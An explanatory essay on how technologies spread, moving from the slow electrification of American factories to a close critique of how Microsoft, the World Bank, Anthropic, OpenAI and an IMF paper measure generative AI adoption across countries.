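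These numbers are based on few countries. Only 23 of 110 estimates for 2G passed the tests for plausibility and precision, and the three generations together have 15 usable intensity estimates for advanced economies, which serve as the benchmark. The corresponding test for adoption lags uses 12 such estimates and points the other way. After 1990, lags fall by 7.0% a year in advanced economies and by 5.4% in developing ones. Fink and colleagues advise caution about that result, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The same caution should apply to the finding on intensity.

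WIPO describes large remaining differences in network quality, digital skills and affordability. It reports that 12% of Africans had access to 5G in 2023, compared with 74% of Europeans, so even the gap in coverage can reopen when a better network is introduced.

Generative AI had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release, according to WIPO. Countries therefore differ little in when they first used it, but the history of computers and the internet gives no reason to assume that they will all come to use it to the same extent.

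### Forty years to rebuild the factory

Deep use of a technology can take decades even in a country that adopts it early. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first electric motor in an American factory to about 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. At that time, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned metal shafts that ran the length of every ceiling, and leather belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop work in the entire building.

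Factories first used electric motors to drive their existing shafts and belts. A textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, placed its motors in the basement near the engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, under "group drive", each cluster of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. "Unit drive" put a separate motor on each machine and eliminated the shafts.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain that without heavy shafts overhead, factory owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order of the work. Owners could also rewire one department without stopping the others. Most of the gain came from this reorganisation, and a smaller part from energy savings.

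David and Wright give two main reasons for the delay. Power from large central stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. Owners also had little reason to scrap steam-powered plants that still worked, so many firms added motors to the equipment they had. The investment boom of the 1920s gave them the chance to build new plants around unit drive. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929, more than four decades after the first motor.

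Productivity improved on the same timetable. Devine reports that output per hour of labour in manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half over the next ten years. David and Wright find that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, as one would expect from a technology that all of them used.

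Changes in the labour market also contributed. The First World War and the laws that followed it ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. This gave employers strong reasons to save labour and to hire and keep more capable workers. David and Wright argue that these changes and electrification reinforced each other, which makes it hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

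#### Countries that started later

Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, well after American utilities had built large regional networks, but by the end of the 1930s its factories had essentially caught up with American ones in their use of electric power. Japan, using borrowed technology, had moved further towards electric power than the United States by 1930. Many Japanese workshops were small and had never had steam engines, and cheap small motors let them mechanise for the first time.

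David and Wright attribute this fast catch-up to the advantage of adopting later. A country that adopts a mature technology can copy the final design and skip the mistakes that led to it. WIPO gives the more recent example of genetically modified cotton, which took about ten years to reach 80% of cotton land in the United States but five years in South Africa, partly because South Africa had streamlined its approval process.

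A short catch-up time can therefore follow a long usage lag. But Comin and Mestieri count Britain and Japan as Western countries, so these cases don't contradict their finding that intensity stayed low elsewhere. Britain also benefited less than America from the same level of use. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, far below the American rate of more than 5% in the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience adapting to high wages, and that American high schools supplied workers who could learn new routines quickly.

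### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Three years later Paul David argued that factories had needed four decades to reorganise around the electric motor, so offices might need decades to reorganise around computers, and weak productivity growth in the meantime would be unsurprising.

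David and Wright contrast the productivity gains of the 1970s and 1980s, which were scattered across particular industries, with the broad advance of the 1920s. Around 2000, they saw signs that computers might bring a similar advance. American productivity growth had already picked up in the mid-1990s, about two decades after the first personal computers, but the faster growth lasted only around ten years.

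The comparison explains how a useful technology can have no visible effect on productivity statistics for a long time. It can't show that any particular technology will eventually raise productivity, because one that never does looks the same in the early years. Electricity is also a favourable example, since we already know that it raised productivity.

Measures of whether a technology is used can miss how much it is used. The adoption lag for electricity in American factories, measured to first use, would have ended in 1883. Around 1900, a survey of whether owners used electric motors would have found many who did, but it would not have shown that steam still provided about 80% of the power.

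### AI at the same age

The best-known comparison between AI and earlier technologies, Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), uses a yes-or-no survey of this kind. It counts each technology's age from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981 for personal computers, the opening of the network to commercial traffic in 1995 for the internet, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 for generative AI. The first survey, in August 2024, found that 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. Only 20% had used the internet two years after its launch, and 20% had used personal computers after three (Delcid, Gao and Jeon, *Harvard Crimson*, 2024).

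The lead has since grown. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a quarterly series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, puts the share of users at 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Quarterly data also allow the technologies to be compared at more closely matched ages. Generative AI's share was 46.3% two years after ChatGPT's release, more than twice the internet's at the same age, and 55.9% after three years, nearly three times that of personal computers. The series now gives 44.6% for the quarter of the first survey, five points above the figure originally published, but this correction makes little difference to the lead.

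AI's lead over the personal computer is much smaller at work, or absent. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* describes workplace adoption as about as fast as that of personal computers in the 1980s. Much of the early growth in AI use happened outside work. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, the overall share of people using AI rose by more than three percentage points, while the share of employed adults who used it for their jobs fell from 33.3% to 32.7%, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

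The comparison also favours AI because AI spread rapidly partly as a result of the earlier spread of computers, phones and the internet. A personal computer in the early 1980s cost thousands of dollars, and a household that wanted the internet in 1995 usually needed a computer first. ChatGPT was free to anyone who already had a connection and a phone or laptop. AI lacks this advantage where those technologies are scarce. Bengio and colleagues likewise find that AI has spread faster than the personal computer, but estimate that adoption is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

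Adoption looks more modest when measured by frequency of use. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90% of American users use generative AI every week, but only a quarter use it every day. If 62% of adults are users, about 15% use it daily. Bick and colleagues found in late 2024 that 10% of employed people used it every workday. An office worker who occasionally asks a chatbot to tidy up an email is much like the mill owner with a motor in the basement, since neither has changed how the rest of the work is organised.

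Even estimates of the share of people who use AI vary widely. Microsoft's figure for the United States is 33.0%, while the American survey's is 61.8% for the same quarter and a slightly narrower age group. The survey runs online, so it may miss people who rarely use the internet and are unlikely to use chatbots. AI is ahead of the personal computer by 13 points on Microsoft's figure and by 42 points on the survey's.

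## Estimating each country's share of AI users from device data

Microsoft's 33.0% for the United States begins as a record of the websites that people open on Windows computers. Windows sends telemetry (usage data) back to Microsoft unless the user opts out. The company's AI for Good Lab uses these data to calculate the AI User Share, its name for the estimates of AI use among working-age people. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain the method and apply it to 147 economies. They summarise it as three numbers multiplied together:

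AI User Share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

A "desktop device" is any PC, including a laptop, or any tablet. Microsoft's records supply the share of its users who use AI and part of the estimate of how many people have a device. The other inputs are outside estimates of web traffic or assumptions.

### From website visits to a desktop share

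Misra and colleagues look for visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Microsoft's own Copilot. They exclude anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity in a month, an average of three minutes a day. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), this threshold applies to all tracked activity, not just time spent on AI tools. Misra and colleagues mention no minimum for AI use itself, so someone who works in spreadsheets all month and opens ChatGPT once apparently counts as an AI user.

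Filtering out less active people raises the estimate. Suppose Microsoft observes 1,000 people, of whom 700 pass the threshold. If 280 of those 700 use AI and 15 of the other 300 do, the share of AI users is 29.5% for everyone and 40% for the active group. Microsoft would use the 40% figure. That figure is reasonable if the 300 light users do most of their computing, including AI, on another device, but too high if they are rarely online at all. Misra and colleagues give both as reasons why people fall below the threshold.

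Next comes the number of devices. Microsoft counts the Windows devices active each month and divides by Windows's market share to include other makes of computer:

device ratio = active Windows devices ÷ Windows's market share ÷ working-age population

Take a country with ten million people of working age and 5.2 million active Windows devices. If Windows has 80% of the market, the country has 6.5 million devices, or 0.65 per person. Some people own several devices, so the ratio can exceed one in rich countries, and Misra and colleagues rescale it:

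device factor = 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) ÷ (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio) + 0.1

Nine in ten countries have a ratio below the 90th percentile. If that percentile is 1.40 and the lowest ratio is 0.05, the example country's factor is 0.5. If 40% of its observed users use AI, its desktop share is 40% × 0.5 = 20%.

The rescaling of the device data is a judgement. It treats a country at the 90th percentile as though everyone there had a device. Misra and colleagues added 0.1 so that the country with the fewest devices would not have a factor of zero and therefore no AI users. They were right to avoid that, but they offer no measurement to support 0.1 in particular. If 2% of people in that country have a device, its estimated desktop share would be five times too high. The factor also depends on other countries. If the 90th-percentile ratio rose from 1.40 to 1.55, the example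 country's factor would drop from 0.5 to 0.46, even though nothing there had changed.

### Adding phones and removing duplicates

Windows telemetry contains almost nothing about phones, so Misra and colleagues extrapolate. They take the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in each country from StatCounter, a web analytics company, and assume that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same way. They then subtract the people who use AI on both:

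mobile share = desktop share × mobile factor

AI User Share = desktop share + mobile share − (desktop share × mobile share)

With a mobile factor of 1.2, the example country's mobile share is 24%. Adding the 20% desktop share gives 44%, and subtracting an overlap of 20% × 24% = 4.8% leaves 39.2%. Nearly half of that total comes from the phone extrapolation.

Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the phone assumption is difficult to validate. It could be wrong in either direction, since people may watch videos on their phones but save AI for work at a desk, or they may prefer a chatbot's app to its website. StatCounter's ratio also measures traffic, not people, so it overstates the number of phone users if each of them browses more than a desktop user does. The result is sensitive to these errors. A mobile factor of 0.9 would give the country 34.4%, and 1.5 would give it 44.0%.

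A rule for extreme values makes the estimates worse for some countries. When a country's mobile ratio is more than 1.8 times its regional average, Misra and colleagues replace it with that average. Suppose the regional average is 1.2, which puts the cutoff at 2.16. A country with a desktop share of 20% and a mobile ratio of 2.1 keeps its ratio, and its estimated total is 53.6%. At 2.2, the ratio would be replaced with 1.2 and the total would fall to 39.2%, so a small increase in phone traffic would lower estimated AI use by about 14 percentage points.

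The subtraction for overlap assumes that using AI on a computer and using it on a phone are statistically independent, meaning that someone who does one is no more likely than anyone else to do the other. Misra and colleagues say the true overlap is probably larger, so the total may be slightly too high. The overestimate may be more than slight. If half of the desktop users in the example also used AI on their phones, the total would be 34%, and if all of them did, it would be 24%.

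### Countries where few people share their data

In some countries, particularly in parts of Europe, the vast majority of Windows users opt out of telemetry. Where the opt-in rate is below the world average, Misra and colleagues mix the country's observed share of AI users with the worldwide one before making any of the other adjustments:

adjusted share = (α ÷ ᾱ) × γ + (1 − α ÷ ᾱ) × γ̄

Here α is the country's opt-in rate and γ is the share of its observed users who use AI. A bar over either letter marks the world average. For countries with above-average opt-in rates, the estimate uses their own γ.

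If the example country's opt-in rate were half the world average instead of equal to it, its own data and the world's would each get a weight of one half. If 20% of observed users worldwide use AI, the country's 40% would become 30%. Its desktop share would then be 15% and its mobile share 18%, and the final estimate would fall from 39.2% to 30.3%, even though nobody had changed their behaviour. For a country where 10% of observed users use AI, the same drop in the opt-in rate would raise the estimate from 10.7% to 15.8%.

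Blending therefore makes countries look more alike than they are. It also understates change. If AI use among the country's observed users rose by ten points while the world average stayed the same, the adjusted share would rise by five points.

The adjustment makes most sense for small samples, where chance can push a figure up or down. But a country with 20 million Windows users and an opt-in rate of 10% provides data on two million people, so chance errors are negligible. A more serious worry is that people who share their data may differ from those who refuse, and mixing in the world average does not correct for that.

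The lab uses a more local version of the same idea for estimates within the United States. In *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026) deal with small county samples and errors in locating users by internet address. Their statistical model makes each county's estimate more stable, partly by using data from neighbouring counties. A county probably resembles its neighbours more than a European country resembles the world.

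### Borrowed and missing data

Only 111 of the 147 economies have their own estimates. The other 36 have too little traffic or too few people, so Misra and colleagues pool them with nearby countries and give every country in a pool the same figure. In the first half of 2025, Ethiopia, Tanzania, Uganda and five other East African countries all had an AI User Share of 6.37%. Nigeria, the most populous country in Africa, had the same figure as 11 other countries, 8.71%.

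Pooled figures can mislead when other researchers, or Microsoft itself, treat them as national data. Microsoft partly attributes Malawi's low AI use to language, but the 8.91% listed for Malawi in the lab's table is an average across Malawi, Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique, so it can't show anything specific to Malawi. The table also divides each country's AI User Share by the proportion of people online. For Uganda, an East African average is divided by the small proportion of Ugandans who are online, which gives 66%, higher than Singapore's 61%.

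Misra and colleagues exclude pooled estimates from their main comparison of internet users. In the 15 remaining economies with the lowest internet access, AI users make up 9% of the working-age population but 23% of people online, compared with an average of 20% of people online elsewhere. Misra and colleagues conclude that these countries lack access to AI more than demand for it.

That conclusion may be right, but the method is biased towards it. Where computers are scarce, their owners tend to be richer and better educated than other people, and the mobile factor applies those owners' habits to everyone with a phone. The 0.1 in the device factor raises the estimates further. Misra and colleagues cite Google searches for "ChatGPT" as supporting evidence, which were exceptionally high in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama. But they estimate that only 12% of people online in Sri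 Lanka and 16% in Peru use AI, both below average.

Telemetry is also limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The lab still published estimates of 7.6% for Russia, 9.6% for Iran and 15.4% for China, without margins of error. China's estimate matters most because of the country's large population. Misra and colleagues estimated that China had 195 million AI users when its share was 20%, which implies a working-age population of about 975 million, or about 18% of the world's. If China's true share were ten percentage points higher than the estimate, the world figure would rise by 1.8 points.

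China's figures also depend on the list of 19 services. The lab found that the share there rose from 8% to 20% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025. The list includes DeepSeek but omits Doubao and Kimi, two popular Chinese chatbots, so anyone who switched from Doubao to DeepSeek would have looked like a new AI user.

### Results since 2025

Microsoft has released four sets of estimates, the most recent on 21 September 2026. The table combines figures from Misra and colleagues, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and, for the second quarter, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026).

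| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 41.7% | 44.6% | 48.4% | 49.9% |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
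| Germany | 26.5% | 28.6% | 31.1% | 32.3% |

Press accounts differ on the United Arab Emirates' share of AI users in the second quarter. IT之家 gives 70.1%, while Al Bayan, อินโฟเควสท์ and Al-Ittihad's *مايكروسوفت* (2026) give 73.3%. Microsoft published 70.1% for the first quarter, so IT之家 probably repeated that figure by mistake.

The world figure rose by 1.5 points from the second column to the third and by 1.0 from the third to the fourth, but the columns cover periods of different lengths, so the smaller rise doesn't necessarily mean that growth slowed. If each figure is an average over its period, the midpoints are four and a half months apart in the first case and three in the second, and the pace is the same in both, a third of a point per month.

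### Levels, ranks or trends?

The proportional trend within a country is the most reliable measure, because many of the errors cancel out. If the share of observed users on AI in the example country rises from 40% to 44%, a mobile factor of 1.2 gives an AI User Share that grows by 8.7%, from 39.2% to 42.6%. A factor of 0.9 gives growth of 8.8%, from 34.4% to 37.4%. An error of this size in the mobile factor shifts the level by almost five points but hardly affects the growth rate.

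Comparing a country's estimates over time works only while the errors stay constant. If people move from chatbot websites on computers to phone apps faster than they move the rest of their browsing, Microsoft will miss some of the growth in AI use. If a change in privacy settings cuts a country's opt-in rate, its estimate will drift towards the world average. Large jumps are easier to trust than small quarterly changes, especially when they have a plausible cause. South Korea's share rose by about five points in the second half of 2025, and Microsoft's first-quarter report links this to the release of GPT-5, an OpenAI model that was much better at Korean than its predecessors.

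Ranks are less reliable. An error that affects every country equally doesn't change them, but opt-in rates, device counts and mobile ratios vary by country. In the first-quarter table, a 4.8-point error, as in the mobile-factor example, would move Belgium from 12th place to 17th. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore are much more secure in the top two places, because Singapore is more than 14 points ahead of third-placed Ireland.

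A change in a country's rank can mean little, as the United States shows. It fell from 23rd to 24th in the second half of 2025, and Microsoft (2026) presented this as evidence that leadership in developing AI does not by itself bring wide adoption. But the American share had risen by two points, and the country dropped a place because South Korea overtook it. The next quarter it climbed to 21st by passing Denmark, Germany and Poland, all of which it led by 0.3 points or less. When it stayed 21st in the second quarter of 2026, MediaPost (2026) ran the headline *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls*, although the share had risen by another 1.7 points. Comparing levels is more useful. American use is well below that of France or Singapore and close to that of Germany.

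The levels are the weakest part. They depend on the device factor, the mobile factor and the overlap all being about right, and the American survey's much higher figure is a reason to doubt that they are. The same weakness affects comparisons between rich and poor countries. Misra and colleagues find that AI User Share rises with income per person, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly). Part of that correlation comes from the formula, which multiplies by a measure of how many computers a country has, and richer countries have more. The link is partly real, because people without a device can't use AI, but the formula would produce a correlation even if computer owners everywhere used AI equally.

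### Estimates from web traffic

The World Bank estimates AI use from website visits instead of activity on computers. In *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, Liu, Huang and Wang (2025) use traffic estimates from the web analytics company Semrush for the 60 most-visited generative AI tools. They report that 24% of internet users in high-income countries use ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. ChatGPT is unavailable in China, which lowers the upper-middle-income figure.

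These results are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's. Misra and colleagues estimate that 17% of internet users in Rwanda and 23% in Gambia use AI. Both are low-income countries with their own estimates. Some of the difference arises because the World Bank's 0.7% covers only ChatGPT, but other tools would need to be more than 20 times as popular as ChatGPT to account for all of it. More likely, Microsoft's method overstates AI use among people who have only a phone. Semrush may also miss some of that use. AI use in the poorest countries could lie anywhere in a wide range, so neither set of figures is enough to determine whether demand there is already high.

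Web traffic is also an imperfect measure. Misra and colleagues point out that an earlier World Bank ranking, which used ChatGPT traffic per internet user, put Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis at the top, probably because a few heavy users can dominate the traffic of a very small country. Microsoft's estimate for Suriname, 8.34%, is not much help either, because it is a regional average. Liu and Wang checked Semrush's estimates against Google searches, app downloads and a competing analytics firm, and found similar patterns. Those checks support the trends more than the number of users. Outsiders can't repeat either calculation in full, because Microsoft keeps its telemetry private and the World Bank can't release Semrush's data.

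The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* tries to count people more directly, using estimates of unique visitors to the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from February 2024 to March 2026. Counting each visitor once stops heavy users from inflating a small country's total. But the estimates leave out people who use only a chatbot's phone app, and they are a poor guide to AI use in China because they cover no Chinese service.

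## Measuring the amount and kind of AI use from AI companies' records

Counting users doesn't show how much they use AI. Companies that run chatbots can use their conversation records to measure how much people in each country use their products and what for. They can also estimate how hard the tasks are and how many decisions people leave to the AI. But each company has records only of its own customers, and it profits when they use its product more.

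### The Anthropic AI Usage Index

Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, publishes country data in a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index. Its main measure for comparing countries is the Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI):

AUI = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the world's working-age population

Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026) gives Australia 1.6% of the conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer chatbot, and an AUI of 4.1. Together the two figures imply Australia's share of the world's working-age population:

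1.6% ÷ 4.1 = 0.39%

Australia ranked eleventh in total use, but seventh per person, behind Singapore, Israel, Luxembourg, Switzerland, the United States and Canada. India ranked second in total use in late 2025, but its population is so large that Anthropic had put the country's AUI at only 0.27 that September.

The AUI compares countries with each other, so it doesn't show overall growth. If Claude use doubled everywhere, every country's index would stay the same. The index also combines the share of people who use Claude with how much they use it, so Australia's 4.1 could reflect more users, heavier use or both.

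An AUI of 1 may not be the average among countries where people can use Claude. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, which has about 18% of the world's working-age people according to Microsoft's figures. If the AUI's denominator includes them, the average for everyone else is about 1.2 (1 ÷ 0.82), so a country with an index of 1.1 is below average among countries with access.

### How Claude classifies conversations

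For its January report, Anthropic (2026) took a random sample of one million Claude.ai conversations from 13 to 20 November 2025. The company located each conversation by its internet address and excluded traffic from known VPNs, which hide a user's location. To protect privacy, it withholds results for small groups, such as a task with fewer than 15 conversations in a given country.

Claude then answers a fixed set of questions about each anonymised transcript. For one question, it picks the task that best matches the conversation from O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. Its answers to other questions provide the measures in this table.

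| Measure | What Claude estimates | Claude.ai average, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Time a skilled person would need without AI | 3.1 hours |
| Skill | Years of schooling needed to understand the user's request | 12.2 |
| Autonomy | How far the user leaves decisions to Claude, from 1 to 5 | About 3.5 |
| Success | Whether Claude completed the task | 67% |
| Purpose | Work, coursework or personal | 46%, 19% and 35% |

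Autonomy differs from automation, which Anthropic also tracks. A user who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French has automated the task but left Claude little to decide, whereas a request for a website leaves it hundreds of choices.

These measures show differences that a count of conversations would not. Requests for help with software and with everyday personal tasks get about the same autonomy score, but Claude estimates that the software requests would take a person 3.3 hours and the personal ones 1.8 hours. It also estimates that it succeeds at 61% of the software requests and 78% of the personal ones.

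Anthropic claims only "directional accuracy" for the measures, meaning that harder tasks should score higher on average even if individual scores are wrong. Its staff compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts from users who had sent feedback, and those users may not be typical. Success is probably the least reliable measure, because Claude judges its own work and a transcript often ends before anyone knows whether the code ran or the letter got a reply.

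### Use in richer and poorer countries

A country with 1% more income per person has about 0.7% more Claude use per person. At that rate, a country with twice the income per person would have about 1.6 times the use per person, and one with ten times the income would have about five times the use.

The link between income and AI use may partly reflect the kind of work people do. Western Australia has the highest output per person of any Australian state, but its AUI, measured against the rest of Australia, is only 0.68. New South Wales has slightly below-average output per person but an AUI of 1.20. Anthropic attributes this to Western Australia's reliance on mining and New South Wales's larger share of workers in finance, technology and professional services. Eight states and territories are too few to prove this, but Claude use is also higher in American states with more computing workers.

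Software is the most common use of Claude in every country Anthropic tracked in September 2025, but it makes up a larger share where use is low. Coursework is also more common in poorer countries. It makes up 7% of conversations in Australia and two to three times that share in countries with lower use. As use grows, people use Claude for a wider range of tasks, such as office correspondence and health questions. Anthropic suggests that the first users in any country tend to be programmers and students with a specific need, and that casual users come later.

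People in low-use countries also bring longer tasks and delegate more, so a regulator there might need to look at how people use AI even while the share of users is still small. The difference in autonomy is modest, though. Australia's score of 3.38 is towards the low end, and the worldwide average is about 3.5.

Anthropic's estimate for automation is harder to believe, though its direction is more credible than its size. The September summary links 1% more use per person to roughly 3% less automation, after allowing for the mix of tasks. If that relationship held across larger differences, a country with twice another's use per person would have only about an eighth of the other's automation rate.

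The latest edition, from June 2026, adds a survey that links about 9,700 people's answers to their Claude use (Anthropic, 2026). Respondents in high-income countries estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their own work than other respondents did, by about ten percentage points. This fits the pattern of heavier delegation in poorer countries. But the survey reached only regular Claude users, of whom 30% worked in computing occupations and 12% were women, so it doesn't represent a country's whole workforce.

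### Are countries converging?

In its headline on the January edition, the *Financial Times* said rich countries' greater use of AI risked deepening inequality. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) objected that Anthropic's report doesn't really support this. The objection is right about use, because Anthropic found no evidence that low-use countries were catching up or that high-use countries were pulling away between August and November 2025.

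The headline is easier to defend as a warning about incomes, since even a stable gap in AI use could widen the income gap if AI makes its users more productive. Anthropic had raised this possibility in September 2025. Conversation records can't show whether this is happening, because they don't measure income.

A month after the *Financial Times* story, the gap in use did appear to widen. Anthropic's March report (2026), based on conversations from 5 to 12 February, found that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%. This measure seems to give each country equal weight, so Luxembourg counts as much as India, and a few small countries could produce a three-point change.

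School holidays may also have contributed. Coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November to 12% in February, partly because students in some countries were on a break. Since coursework is a larger part of Claude use in poorer countries, a seasonal drop in coursework would tend to reduce use more there than in richer countries.

Within the United States, the states have been converging. Anthropic models this with one equation:

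AUI now = (AUI three months ago)^β

If β is 1, each state's index stays the same, and if it is below 1, every state's index moves towards 1, the national average. The simplest estimate of β from the August and November data was 0.77. At that rate, a state with an index of 2 would fall to 1.7 in three months, and 90% of its gap with the national average (measured in logarithms) would close in a little over two years.

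That estimate was probably too low because of chance errors in the samples. A state that looks unusually low in August by chance will tend to look higher in November, even if use there hasn't changed. Anthropic corrected for this by predicting each state's August index from its mix of occupations, which those sampling errors don't affect. The correction raised β to between 0.86 and 0.89, which implies about four to five years. The January report therefore gave a range of two to five years for states to reach roughly equal use.

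With February's data, Anthropic revised the range to five to nine years. One more quarter of data almost doubled the estimate, so neither range is a firm forecast. The equation also assumes that every state will end up at the same level, which is doubtful if places with many programmers always have more use for Claude. February's convergence estimates are still the latest, since the June edition gave no new ones.

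### OpenAI's measure of "thinking"

OpenAI measures how deeply people use ChatGPT by how much computation goes into the answers. Its reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and the company counts these steps in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) calls the number of reasoning tokens per active user "thinking capabilities". It compares only subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, who pay $20 a month and all have access to the same reasoning models.

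A "power user", at the 95th percentile, uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. Among the more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users, the leading countries use three times as much per person as the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest averages.

"Per person" here means per active subscriber, not per resident. Suppose two countries, Alda and Bora, each have ten million working-age people, but Alda has a million subscribers and Bora has only 20,000. If each Boran subscriber uses three times as many tokens as each Aldan one, Bora leads on OpenAI's measure, even though Alda uses about 17 times as many tokens per working-age person.

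OpenAI acknowledges the selection problem. Where $20 is a larger share of monthly income, the people who pay it are likely to be unusually keen users. Pakistan's high average is therefore good evidence that some Pakistanis use AI intensively, but not of how intensively the country as a whole uses it.

heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticises the company for treating heavy use of reasoning as a sign of productivity. A model may produce many tokens because a problem is hard, but also because the user asked a muddled question. The sevenfold gap shows that a minority of subscribers use far more than the rest, but someone who only needs help with emails has no reason to catch up with them.

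### OpenAI's country rankings

OpenAI's public data series, Signals, covers individual ChatGPT accounts in far more countries. *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October with data through September, ranks countries by messages sent per person. It excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

According to OpenAI, the first version of the method sampled 100,000 messages a month from accounts with a declared age of at least 18. Software classified the messages, and the company added random noise to the totals so that nobody could tell whether a particular message was in the sample. OpenAI divided each country's share of messages by that country's population and published only the resulting rank.

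Changes in countries' ranks can't show whether the gap in AI use between them is closing. If three countries send 100, 20 and 19 messages per person in one quarter and 200, 30 and 31 in the next, the third overtakes the second, but the leader goes from sending 5.3 times as many messages per person as the third to 6.5 times as many. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) announced that "the adoption gap is closing", based on a map of changes in rank across 144 countries between the first and second quarters. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica were among the biggest climbers.

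OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) has better evidence. Relative to its July 2023 level, the number of weekly users has grown fastest in Africa and Asia and in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, health and education. This narrows the ratio between richer and poorer countries, but not necessarily the gap in percentage points.

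New users also take time to build up their use. OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. Anthropic found that people who joined at least six months earlier have a success rate about four percentage points higher than newer users, after allowing for their tasks, country and choice of model. Some of this may be because satisfied customers stay and others leave. If experience accounts for part of it, a country whose users mostly joined this year will lag in both the amount of use and the results, even after the share of its people who use AI has caught up.

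### The IMF paper

*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), uses five waves of Anthropic's data, from January 2025 to February 2026. The last three waves include country data. The paper uses this data to measure both the value of the time AI saves and which occupations benefit.

The value, which they call the labour cost equivalent, is

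conversations × hours saved per conversation × hourly wage

For example, an estimated 34.2 million conversations a week are about modifying existing software. Claude's estimates imply that each saves 3.24 hours. At the American wage of $50.89 an hour, the time saved is worth $5.64 billion a week, or $293 billion a year. Repeating the calculation for all tasks in 86 countries, using each country's wages, gives $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of their combined GDP. The share is 4.2% in high-income countries, about 0.6% in middle-income ones and 0.1% in low-income ones.

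The total depends heavily on guesses about volume. Fan and Nguyen start from an outside estimate of 18.9 million monthly Claude users and assume that half are active each day, with three conversations each. They also assume that Claude has a quarter of the professional market and that other companies' customers do the same things with AI. Under different assumptions, their total ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. That range appears to be based on a central figure of $2.9 trillion, and scaling from $2.7 trillion instead gives about $1.4 trillion to $5.6 trillion.

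A larger problem is that the calculation treats almost all use as paid work. Fan and Nguyen match 96% of classified conversations to an occupational task, but by Anthropic's count only 46% of February's conversations were for work. When a student gets help with an essay, the formula adds two and a half hours of an education worker's wages. The result is better understood as a rough estimate of the value of the time AI might save, and Fan and Nguyen also warn against treating it as an addition to GDP.

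#### Who benefits within each country

The second measure, the AI concentration index, runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the time savings go mainly to better-paid occupations:

index = (2 ÷ μ) × sum of [g × (R − ½) × e]

For each occupational group, g is its share of the hours saved, e is its share of employment, and R is its rank in the country's wage distribution, from 0 to 1. μ is the sum of g × e across all groups. If three groups of equal size, ordered from lowest to highest paid, account for 10%, 20% and 70% of the hours saved, the index is 0.4.

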